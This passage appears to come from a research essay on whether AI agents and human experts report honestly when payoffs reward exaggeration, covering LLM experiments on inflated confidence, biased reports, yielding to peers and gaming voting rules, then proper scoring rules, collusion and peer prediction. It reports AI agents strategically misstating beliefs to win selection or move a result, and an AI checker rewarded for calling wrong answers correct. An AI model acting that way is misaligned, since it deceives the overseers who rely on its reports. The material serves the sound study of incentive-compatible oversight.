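A better way to test whether agents report strategically is to change only the reward for a high report. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using groups of six agents that searched the web for documents. Each agent stated its confidence that its document was relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a coordinator used only the two agents that stated the highest confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's document, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoff rules.

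When the payoff depended only on being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a Brier score, which penalises inaccurate confidence, reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents still crossed. An agent just below the cut-off can gain a lot from a small exaggeration, because overstating a belief of 0.60 by 0.05 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, while crossing the cut-off earns the full payoff for selection.

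Zhou and colleagues also gave agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of every possible report. With this tool, 75.3% crossed the cut-off under the selection payoff with the Brier score. Only 2.1% did when an added payment cancelled the benefit of being selected. The agents, a mixture of small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, largely reported whatever raised their expected payoff.

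That is good evidence of strategic exaggeration, although the payoffs existed only in the prompt and the coordinator selected reports instead of averaging them. An average has no cut-off to cross, so each extra point of exaggeration moves it by the same small amount.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a reporter with a target. A model was shown a number between 0 and 1 and asked to send a message to a receiver who wanted to act on the true number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver acted on the true number plus a bias of 0.01 to 0.12. Across eight models and 39,569 messages, the models usually reported the true number plus the bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. When the bias was zero, the models reported the truth. Telling them to be honest, instead of to maximise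 their payoff, made almost no difference.

This exaggeration gained the models nothing against a receiver who knew the bias and subtracted it. Game theory predicts that a sender in this position will reveal only a range that contains the number. The four reasoning models could often state the right range when the prompt told them how many ranges to use, but they did not adopt this strategy unprompted.

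If the receiver takes a report at face value, an agent's best response is to report its target. This is the averaging formula, x = nt − S, for a group of one. In a group of five, an agent with a target of 60 whose colleagues all report 50 would have to report 100 to bring the average to 60. We can't tell from the study whether models would work that out or just report 60.

### Agents that give way

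Agents in groups often give in to their peers rather than exaggerate. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent answered questions after reading the answers and reasons of five others. The researchers secretly told anywhere from zero to five of these peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. With five, Gemma3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Longer arguments and more capable peers also misled the deciding agent more.

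The experiment used older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The deciding agent had not committed to an answer before reading the others, and it had no warning that anyone might be lying. Siding with three peers out of five is sensible when peers are honest, so the collapse may reflect misplaced trust more than giving in to pressure.

Newer models can be much firmer when they have formed their own estimate. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine models acted as an auditor's assistants. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, the audit team expected $1.95 million, and the documents supported $1.4 million. After the model gave its estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low, without offering evidence. Wang tested 15 follow-up messages on 48 first estimates from each model,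 for 6,480 trials. The analysis uses the 371 of 432 first estimates that matched the documents.

The client's finance chief, who wanted a lower figure, got one in only 2 of 371 trials. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic also rarely lowered their estimates under pressure from inside the audit firm, doing so in 10 of 538 trials. They raised their estimates more often, in 25% of trials when the partner in charge called the figure too low and in 19% when a colleague did, compared with 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm it. When the partner called the figure too low, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Two open-weight models followed the partner in either direction. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate in all 38 trials in which the partner wanted a lower one, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 43 of 48.

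A higher figure is the cautious choice in these accounts, so the six models mostly erred in the same direction. If several such agents revised their estimates after the partner's comment, averaging would not cancel the shift.

Some messages hinted that the human auditor might get a promotion or a job with the client. These hints made the models yield less often, in 52 of 1,484 trials compared with 194 when the extra sentence was irrelevant. When the hint came from the client, the models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials. In the document-search experiment, by contrast, an incentive made agents exaggerate. That payoff was part of the task's rules, whereas the offer to the auditor looked like an improper inducement to someone else, which auditors are trained to handle under professional codes. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses a bribe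 will also refuse to game a scoring rule.

Agents can also compromise too much when nobody is pressing them. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One member had expert information about all the items. Even when the researchers told the team who the expert was, the team's ranking had about 82% more error than the expert's own. Teams did worse when non-experts proposed a middle position and when experts moved toward the non-experts' views. In the coin example, by contrast, the expert could help the group by exaggerating.

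On standard tests, Pappu and colleagues compared each team with an ideal team that was right whenever any member had been right alone. When the teams weren't told which member was strongest on each question, they scored 6.3% to 41.1% below this ideal. The comparison is demanding because the ideal team gets credit for members' lucky guesses. The gap was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the teams scored 28%, the best single model scored 29%, and the ideal was 47.5%.

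The same tendency to compromise protected teams from sabotage, so one member instructed to ruin the ranking did little damage. Ko and colleagues similarly found that their models mostly resisted one misleading peer but not a majority.

Agents can yield too early and hold on too long in the same discussion. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found premature consensus in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. They found a persistent misunderstanding of the problem in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones, a difference that is partly to be expected because a group that never corrects a misunderstanding will seldom end up right. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

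### Overreaction when everyone wants the same result

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which exaggeration has no selfish purpose. Between 2 and 17 players each choose a number, and they all try to make the numbers add up to a hidden total. They can't communicate. After each round they learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. They have 15 rounds to match the total exactly.

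Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 less than the target. If each player adds 10, they succeed, but if each adds 30 to fix the whole error alone, they overshoot by 60. The models made a milder version of this mistake. For every point of error, groups of models changed their sum by about 1.39 points, while groups of people changed theirs by 0.77. After a shortfall of 30, a typical group of models would have ended up about 12 too high, and a typical human group about 7 too low. The smallest groups had two players, so if every model had tried to fix the whole error alone, the sum would have changed by at least 2 points per point of error.

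People who undershoot move steadily closer to the total, while models that overshoot swing back and forth. Groups of two or three people needed 4.3 rounds on average when they knew the size of the error. Groups of two or three copies of one model needed between 5.0 and 11.3, depending on the model and prompt. The models also changed their numbers much more often than people did. No model kept the same number for a whole game, but 19% of players in the largest human groups did, which left fewer people to coordinate.

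This game used older models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the result still complicates the feedback test for strategy. An agent that lowers its report when the others' reports rise may be acting strategically, or it may be trying to make the group right by correcting what it sees as the others' mistake.

### Can agents find the lies that pay?

An agent may report honestly because it is honest or because it can't find a lie that would help it. To tell these apart, a researcher has to know which lies would have helped. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, propose a test that finds them all. The agent sees its own ranking of the candidates, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. A program computes the winner for every ballot the agent could cast. A lie helps if it elects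 a candidate the agent ranks above the one its honest ballot would elect.

For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C, while two other voters put B first and two put C first. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to C. If the agent honestly puts A first, B and C tie and C wins. Of the six rankings it could submit, the two that put B first are profitable misreports because they elect B. With five candidates, the program checks 120 rankings, or 32 ballots under approval voting, where voters mark every candidate they find acceptable.

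The benchmark has 600 elections under five voting rules. A profitable misreport exists in 300 of them, and the rest test whether an agent misreports even when doing so can't help. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to compare prompts that ask for sincere, strategic, civic-minded or expert voting, but so far they have published only baselines. A voter who picks ballots at random finds a profitable misreport in 22% of the elections that have one, so a model would have to beat that rate to show skill.

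*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which agents rank possible partners and a rule matches them. It found that agents often misreported their rankings under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to those who rank an option first. Where misreporting was most common, it usually got the agent a partner it liked at least as much as the one it would have got by reporting truthfully. Under a more complicated rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often left agents worse off. So agents may try to game a rule they don't understand well enough to exploit. The mean should be easier to exploit, since an agent that knows the other reports can find its best response with one subtraction.

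### How training could give an agent a motive

Most of these experiments put the incentive in a prompt, but training can also build it into the agent. If exaggerated reports earn more reward, reinforcement learning will make them more common, even if nobody tells the agent to exaggerate.

Suppose an AI debater is trained to win and estimates that its answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the judge picks confident debaters more often, the debater will learn to claim 90%. Once its opponent learns to do the same, neither has an advantage and the judge learns less from both. Admitting an error would also lose the debate, so this training encourages agents to hold their ground.

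Rewarding an agent for its own accuracy changes its incentive. Under the Brier score, the debater who believes 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.33 for reporting 90%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward agents for calibrated confidence and correct answers. Its agents' confidence also determines how much influence their answers have. This is safe as long as agents aren't rewarded for influence itself. If they were, they would have the same incentive to exaggerate as the agents competing for selection.

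Training can also improve how agents respond to one another. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model on debates with itself, so that the revisions it makes after reading other answers tend to move toward the truth. An agent trained this way should keep a right answer and change a wrong one, which a reward for winning would not teach it to do.

Rewarding agents for the team's result removes the conflict between them but can still favour exaggeration. If the reward depends on the accuracy of an average, an agent with private evidence should overweight that evidence in its report, like the expert who reports 10 while believing 50. The agent may learn this slowly, because one report barely moves a large team's average and the other agents' errors can easily hide its effect on the reward.

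Training can directly reward stubbornness. To stop the constant switching in their coordination game, Maini and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with a reward for keeping its number if another AI model rated its explanation coherent, and no reward for changing it. After training, the model kept its number more often. That may help a group settle, but the reward did not depend on whether keeping the number brought the group closer to the total.

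Models can also learn to overstate from ordinary training on human ratings. Prasad and Nguyen cite research showing that such training makes models express high certainty even when they are wrong. If raters like confident answers, a model can learn to sound sure without having any target for a group's result. The overconfidence in the debates may have begun this way, as exaggeration that was rewarded in training and continued after the reward was gone.

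### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have given AI agents different targets for a group's result and compared their reports under the mean and the median. An inexpensive experiment could do this with five agents, each reporting a number from 0 to 100. Their targets would be 5, 10, 65, 70 and 75, and each agent's payoff would fall as the result moved away from its target. Fresh copies of the same agents would play under each rule.

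| Behaviour | Reports under the mean | Mean | Reports under the median | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5, 10, 65, 70, 75 | 45 | 5, 10, 65, 70, 75 | 65 |
| Strategic | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | 5, 10, 65, 70, 75 | 65 |
| Always extreme | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 60 | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 100 |

Li and colleagues' theory predicts that the strategic reports are the equilibrium under the mean. Under the median, honest reporting is also an equilibrium, but as in the Cyprus experiment, only the agent with the middle target, here 65, loses anything by exaggerating. That agent's reports therefore best show whether it exaggerates strategically or out of habit. A strategic agent with that target reports 100 under the mean and 65 under the median, while one that exaggerates out of habit reports 100 under both and gets a worse result under the median.

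A program could score all 101 whole-number reports each agent could give, as the voting benchmark does with ballots. This would distinguish honest agents from those that tried to manipulate the mean but miscalculated. Hiding the other agents' targets in some runs would show how much the agents depend on that information. Researchers could also repeat the test after training the agents on the payoffs, since a motive described in a prompt may affect them less than one reinforced by training.

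A second version should use a question with a right answer. Each agent would see evidence about, for example, the success rate of a cyberattack, and would have a target 20 points above what the evidence supports. The researchers would ask each agent for two estimates, one to be combined with the other agents' estimates and a confidential one rewarded only for accuracy. If the gap between the two estimates grew with the size of the group under the mean but not under the median, the agent would be exaggerating more to make up for its smaller weight in the average. If the gap stayed at 20 points, the agent would be reporting its target, as the models did with a single receiver.

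## Does paying for accuracy keep reports honest?

A confidential estimate shows what an expert believes only if the reward makes honesty the expert's best choice. Proper scoring rules do this for people who care only about the reward. A panel member who also wants to move the average, win a prize or influence a decision may still gain by misreporting.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment based on the forecast and the outcome. It is strictly proper if an honest report earns the forecaster a higher expected payment than any other report. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the Brier score in dollars. Someone who reports a probability y of rain earns 1 − (1 − y)² if it rains and 1 − y² if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% earns $0.84 if it rains and $0.64 if it doesn't.

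If the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p, the amount they expect to lose from the full dollar is

p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the weather, which the forecaster can't change. The second is zero only when y equals p, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% expects to lose $0.21 by reporting 30% and $0.25 by reporting 10%.

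The cost of a lie is the square of its size, so small exaggerations are very cheap.

The same approach works for quantities, but the overseer has to decide what to ask for. As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, a penalty on the squared error rewards people for reporting the mean of what they expect, while a penalty on the absolute error rewards them for reporting the median. An expert who thinks a cyberattack will probably do little damage but could do an enormous amount should give a much higher figure under the squared penalty than under the absolute one, though both figures would be honest.

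The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected payment, not its risk, as *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) points out. A forecast of 50% earns $0.75 whatever the weather, so cautious people have a reason to shift their forecasts toward 50%. For example, someone who believes the chance is 80%, and whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, does best by reporting about 74%. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) is a recent attempt to design rules for such people. An older solution is to have the score set the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize, since even a cautious person prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

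### When a scored reporter also wants to move the average

Suppose a member of a panel of n people earns money for accuracy but also wants to bring the average to a target t. Let b be this reporter's belief and x their report. They choose x to minimise

k(x − b)² + (average − t)².

The first term is the expected penalty for an inaccurate report, and k is the weight the reporter gives this penalty relative to missing the target.

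Let g be the gap between the target and the average that an honest report would produce. Exaggerating by e = x − b moves the average by e/n, which leaves a gap of g − e/n. The reporter therefore minimises

ke² + (g − e/n)².

At the minimum, exaggerating slightly more would cost as much in accuracy as it gained in influence. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2ke = (2/n)(g − e/n), and solving for e gives

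e = ng/(1 + kn²).

The earlier formula for reporters who find lying unpleasant is the special case in which the target equals the belief.

If the gap is 10 points and the scale has no limits, the best exaggeration, in points, is as follows:

| Panel size | No payment (k = 0) | k = 0.2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A fixed k above zero makes exaggeration shrink rather than grow in large panels, as a dislike of lying does. The decline starts when the panel has more than 1/√k members. When k is 0.2, one strategist moves the average of a five-person panel by 1.7 points, but that of a fifty-person panel by only 0.02.

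Several strategists who want the same thing can distort the average more. If all five members of a panel want the average to be 10 points higher than their honest reports would make it, and k is 0.2, each exaggerates by 5 points in equilibrium and the average rises by 5. With fifty such members and the same k, the average rises by about 0.9 points.

But keeping k fixed means paying each member of a large panel as much as each member of a small one. If the overseer divides a fixed sum among the members, k falls as the panel grows. Suppose k is 1/n, which is again 0.2 for a panel of five. A lone strategist in a panel of a hundred then exaggerates by 9.9 points, although this moves the average by only 0.1. If every member wants the average to be 10 points higher, however, each exaggerates by 5 points whatever the size of the panel, and the average rises by 5. Adding members on a fixed budget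 therefore gives no extra protection against a bias that the whole panel shares.

A Brier score had a similarly partial effect on the AI agents that competed for selection in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Witkowski and colleagues note that payments based on proper scores are rare outside experiments. Organisers more often rank forecasters by their scores and reward those at the top, since a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters" and paid their travel to a conference.

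Ranking forecasters changes their incentive even if the score is proper. Suppose two people forecast the same event, and the one with the better score wins. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20% chance of winning. If they report 95%, they win if it does happen, which raises that chance to 80%.

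Guesses of a quantity have the same problem, as the ox contest suggested. Witkowski and colleagues describe three people who know only that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three guess 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize for the closest guess. If one of them guesses slightly less than 0.5 and the other two still guess 0.5, that person wins nearly half the time.

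At least one winner has described using such a strategy. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball prediction competition on the data-science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find that people who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

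Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse a contest with a very large number of entrants, each of whom has some public and some private evidence. If everyone else is honest, the entries cluster around the figure that the public evidence supports. An entrant who shifts their entry a little from their honest forecast, away from the cluster, would share the prize with noticeably fewer people if they won. Their chance of being right would barely fall, because it peaks at the honest forecast and changes very little close to it.

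In equilibrium, everyone gives their private evidence too much weight. If the public evidence is r times as precise as one person's private evidence, an honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of 1/(1 + r), while a forecaster in the contest gives it (√(1 + 4r) − 1)/(2r). Suppose the public evidence points to economic growth of 2% and a forecaster's equally precise private evidence points to 4%. The honest forecast would be 3%, but the contest forecast would be about 3.2%.

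A desire to look well informed can have the opposite effect. Suppose clients infer the forecaster's private evidence from the forecast and later compare that evidence with actual growth. The forecaster expects growth of 3%, so they want clients to think their evidence pointed to 3% rather than 4%. If the clients assume that forecasts are honest, a forecast of 2.5% creates that impression. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this can't fool clients who understand the incentive, but forecasts then convey less information than honest ones would.

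Some studies of real forecasts have found that high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as the theory of forecasting contests predicts. But people who sincerely overrate their private evidence would make the same errors.

Exaggeration in forecasting contests doesn't always make the average less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which the average of contest forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. In the model, contestants put extra weight on their private evidence, which offsets the average's bias toward shared information. Witkowski and colleagues add that, in practice, more refined methods of combining honest forecasts usually do better than a simple average.

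### Replacing the contest with a lottery

To keep a single prize without encouraging exaggeration, Witkowski and colleagues use a lottery. Each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n)(own score − mean score of the others),

where scores run from 0 to 1. The chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the other people's scores, so the only way to improve their chance is to raise their own expected score, and with a proper score the way to do that is to be honest. The idea of subtracting the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who used it for payments in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.

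In the two-person contest above, the forecaster who believes 80% would have a 50.5% chance of winning the lottery by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%, so honesty is now slightly better. In a contest with a hundred people, the same exaggeration would reduce the chance of winning by only about 0.02 percentage points, so someone with any other reason to exaggerate could ignore the difference.

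Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest needs some randomness to give entrants a strict incentive to report honestly. Without randomness, a contest has only as many possible results as entrants, but each entrant can choose from infinitely many reports. Some changes to a report therefore don't affect who wins, and entrants have no strict reason to avoid them.

Because of this randomness, the best forecaster often loses. Nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a contest with a hundred entrants. Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This could take a very large number of events, because in a contest with a hundred entrants, someone whose expected score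 is 0.05 above the others' average wins each lottery with a probability of 1.05% instead of 1%.

### Forecasters who collude

Strictly proper scoring rules reward honesty from people who act alone. But Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, prove that forecasters who disagree about whether an event will happen can always earn more in total by coordinating their reports, whatever the outcome.

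Freeman and colleagues give an example with three people who believe the chance of rain is 20%, 40% and 60%. Under the Brier score, honest reports earn them $1.84 in total if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If all three report their mean, 40%, they earn $1.92 or $2.52. They can divide the extra 8 cents so that each is better off.

The gain from colluding grows with the square of the disagreement. Chun and Shachter calculate that two experts whose true estimates are 20% and 80% would gain nine times as much by both reporting 50% as two whose estimates are 40% and 60%. Experts therefore gain most from colluding when the overseer most needs to know that they disagree.

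The forecasters do not need to know about the scheme. A website could collect their forecasts, submit the mean in all their names, pay each person what their own forecast would have earned and keep the rest. A company that supplied an overseer with several AI forecasters could do nearly the same.

Chun and Shachter point out that if colluding experts all report their mean belief, the average doesn't change, so an overseer who uses the Brier score and needs only the average may lose little except money. But colluders can also choose a different figure. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three experts believe that the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%, so their mean is 60%. If they all report the same figure, anywhere from 54.6% to 63.7%, they earn more in total than they would by reporting honestly, whether or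 not it rains. They could therefore raise the average by all reporting 63%, and still earn more than they would by being honest.

Paying people relative to the others' scores does not prevent collusion, because a coalition of only some panel members still gains at the expense of the rest. Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment could prevent it. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, provided nobody reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. But even with five people reporting between 10% and 90%, the payments could reach tens of trillions of dollars. Scaling them down would leave many forecasters with almost nothing to gain from honesty.

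Neyman and Roughgarden found a payment rule that stops forecasters from guaranteeing themselves a profit by coordinating, whatever they report. In a panel of n people, the payment starts with the forecaster's own Brier score and subtracts (n − 1)² times the score of the others' average. It then adds or subtracts an amount proportional to the probability that the others' average gave to what actually happened. Any coalition's total payment then depends only on the average of its members' reports, and changing that average reduces the total under at least one outcome. In a panel of ten, however, the score of the others' average counts 81 times as much as the forecaster's own score, so most of each person's payment would depend on what other people said.

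### Forecasts that decide which action is taken

Sometimes a forecast determines whether anyone will check it. Suppose an overseer will adopt whichever of two safety measures an expert rates more likely to work. The expert believes that measure A has a 60% chance of working and measure B a 10% chance, and earns a Brier score only for the forecast about the adopted measure.

If the expert is honest, the overseer adopts A and the expert's expected penalty is 0.24. If the expert gives A a 5% chance, the overseer adopts B, and the expert's honest forecast of 10% for B has an expected penalty of only 0.09. The lie about A brings no penalty because nobody tries A. The expert has steered the overseer to a measure that has a 90% chance of failing, because its failure is easy to predict.

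Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper score fails here because the overseer takes only one action and so sees only that action's outcome.

One solution is for the overseer to choose at random, giving every action at least a small chance, and then divide the penalty by the chance that the chosen action had. If B had a 1% chance, its penalty is multiplied by 100 when the overseer adopts it. On average, every forecast then counts in full, and the expert gains nothing by changing which action is likely to be chosen. But the overseer must sometimes adopt an action that they expect to fail. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that this is unavoidable if experts are to have a strict incentive to be honest about every action.

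The overseer can avoid the randomness by asking the expert to recommend one action and predict only what that action will lead to. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask which payments make both the recommendation and the prediction honest. In the example above, the overseer could add a bonus of 1 if the recommended measure works. The expert then expects 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 for recommending A and 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 for recommending B, so the expert does better by recommending A. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so it doesn't change the incentive to predict honestly.

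These payments are designed for experts who have no other interest in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who prefer some decisions to others. Their preferences can easily outweigh the score, because a small exaggeration lowers their expected score very little.

Suppose an overseer will halt a project if a panel's average estimate of the risk reaches 20%, and five honest reports would average 19%. A member who wants the project halted has to exaggerate by 5 percentage points. If each member is paid up to $1,000 based on their Brier score, exaggerating that much lowers the member's expected payment by only $2.50. In a panel of fifty with the same honest average, the member would have to exaggerate by 50 points, which would lower the expected payment by $250.

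### Paying for improvements on the last forecast

Under market scoring rules, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced, forecasters take turns revising a single public forecast, so there are no separate reports to average. Each forecaster earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it.

For example, the forecast might start at 50%. One trader raises it to 60%, then another raises it to 80%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and then to 0.04, so the traders earn 0.09 and 0.12. If it doesn't happen, they lose 0.11 and 0.28. The overseer pays only for the total improvement from the first forecast to the last, which here can't exceed 0.25, however many people take part.

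A trader who acts only once can't change the previous forecast's score, so they do best by reporting their honest belief. They can take the earlier forecasts into account when forming that belief, which helps when forecasters share evidence. In the coin example, a layperson would set the forecast at 60, and the expert, who has seen all the flips, would then change it to 50, correcting the group's estimate without having to report 10.

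The drawback is that whoever trades last sets the final figure. If the last trader wants it 10 points higher and gives accuracy and influence equal weight (k = 1), the formula for a group of one gives an exaggeration of 5 points, which moves the final figure by the full 5 points. The same person in a five-member panel would move the average by only 0.4 points. Anyone who can trade afterward can earn money by correcting the exaggeration, but they have to recognise it first.

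Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, find that a market can often still combine everyone's information when one trader stands to gain from the decision, as long as all the other traders know this. They can then allow for that interest when they interpret the trader's trades. If they are unsure whether the interest exists and it may be large, they can't tell whether a high forecast reflects evidence or manipulation, and some information is lost.

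Even traders with no outside interest may leave an error in place when the forecasts guide a decision. Suppose the market gives measure A a 70% chance of working and measure B a 60% chance, and the overseer will adopt whichever has the higher forecast. The last trader knows A's true chance is 50%. If they correct the forecast to 50%, the overseer adopts B and nobody learns whether A would have worked, so the trader earns nothing. If they lower it only to 61%, the overseer still adopts A and the trader expects to earn about 0.03.

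## Can comparison with peers keep reports honest when nobody knows the answer?

A scoring rule compares a report with an outcome, but sometimes no outcome is available. No later event reveals the correct score for a chatbot's essay, and a forecast about 2060 can't be checked in time to affect anyone's pay. The overseer can then compare a report only with other people's reports.

### Paying for agreement

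Paying raters when they agree is the obvious approach, but it can fail to keep reports honest, as an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows. In the example, half of all products are good and half are bad. A good product gives 85% of its users a good experience and a bad one gives 45%, so 65% of all experiences are good.

Suppose a rater earns $1 for matching the verdict of an honest rater. After a bad experience, the first rater should think there is a 79% chance that the product is bad. But the honest rater still has a 54% chance of a good experience, because almost half of the people who use a bad product have one. So the first rater earns 54 cents on average by saying "good" and 46 cents by saying "bad". If all raters reason this way, they all say "good", even about a product that disappointed 55% of its users.

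Paying for agreement therefore makes people hide unusual views, while wanting to steer the average makes them exaggerate. The two effects can cancel, but only by luck. Suppose a member of a group of five wants the average to match their own honest score, but loses more money the further their report is from the mean of the others' reports. If both losses are squared distances, honesty is best when the second loss has 0.16 times the weight of the first. Someone who cares more about the money than this shades their report toward the group, and someone who cares less still exaggerates.

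AI judges face the same problem. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier method in which one model answers questions, another checks the answers, and both are rewarded when they agree. If the first model gives a wrong answer, the second can get a higher reward by calling it correct.

### Scoring a forecast of another rater's report

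In the peer-prediction method that Miller and colleagues propose, each rater still gives only a verdict. The overseer, who knows the percentages in the example, turns that verdict into a forecast of what another rater will say. The forecast gives the other rater a 71% chance of saying "good" if the first rater says "good", and a 54% chance if the first says "bad". The overseer then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the first rater based on how well the forecast fits the other's actual verdict.

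With the Brier score and a maximum payment of $1, the payments are as follows:

| First rater's verdict | Forecast of a "good" from the other | Payment if the other says "good" | Payment if the other says "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 71% | $0.92 | $0.49 |
| "Bad" | 54% | $0.78 | $0.71 |

After a bad experience, a rater who expects the other rater to be honest earns 75 cents on average by saying "bad" and 72 cents by saying "good". After a good experience, the same rater earns 79 cents on average by saying "good" and 76 cents by saying "bad". Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and raters who trust the overseer's calculations don't need to work out the payoffs themselves.

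The differences are small, though. Someone who says "good" without trying the product expects 77 cents, only about a cent less than someone who tries it and reports honestly. Miller and colleagues point out that the overseer can make effort worthwhile by multiplying all the payments. Here, the payments would have to be more than 90 times as large to make up for $1 of effort.

There are also other equilibria, such as everyone always saying "good", which earns each rater 92 cents, compared with an average of 78 cents when everyone is honest. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) cite a proof that this problem is unavoidable when two raters choose between two verdicts on a single task and give no other information. They worry that payment might lead people to lie when they would otherwise have been honest. Miller and colleagues suggest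 making the raters fund one another's payments, so that they can't all gain by colluding. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later version makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but the overseer still has to know all the probabilities.

The overseer can estimate those probabilities from past ratings, but a rater may know something that the forecast leaves out. Under the Brier score, the best verdict is the one that produces the forecast closest to the rater's own. Suppose a rater has a bad experience but knows that the other rater is generous and has a 65% chance of saying "good". Saying "good" produces a forecast of 71%, which is closer to 65% than the 54% produced by saying "bad", so the rater expects a better score from saying "good". Miller and colleagues would let raters report such knowledge separately from their verdicts.

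The method also fails if the raters' experiences are unrelated. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do economic theory, reports that an automated reviewer rejected one agent's peer-prediction scheme, which was meant to encourage honest grading. The paper explains that if the figure used to score graders is unrelated to what they saw, always giving the same grade scores at least as well as grading honestly.

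### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the overseer to know any probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Palley and Soll ask a similar pair of questions to correct an average, but Prelec uses the replies to decide what each person earns. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

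Suppose a large crowd rates a bad product, and 55% had a bad experience. Those people predict that 46% of the crowd will say "bad", and the others predict 29%. Prelec scores an answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares. For "bad", that mean is about 37.5%, so the score is ln(55/37.5), or about 0.38. "Good" is less common than predicted and scores about −0.30.

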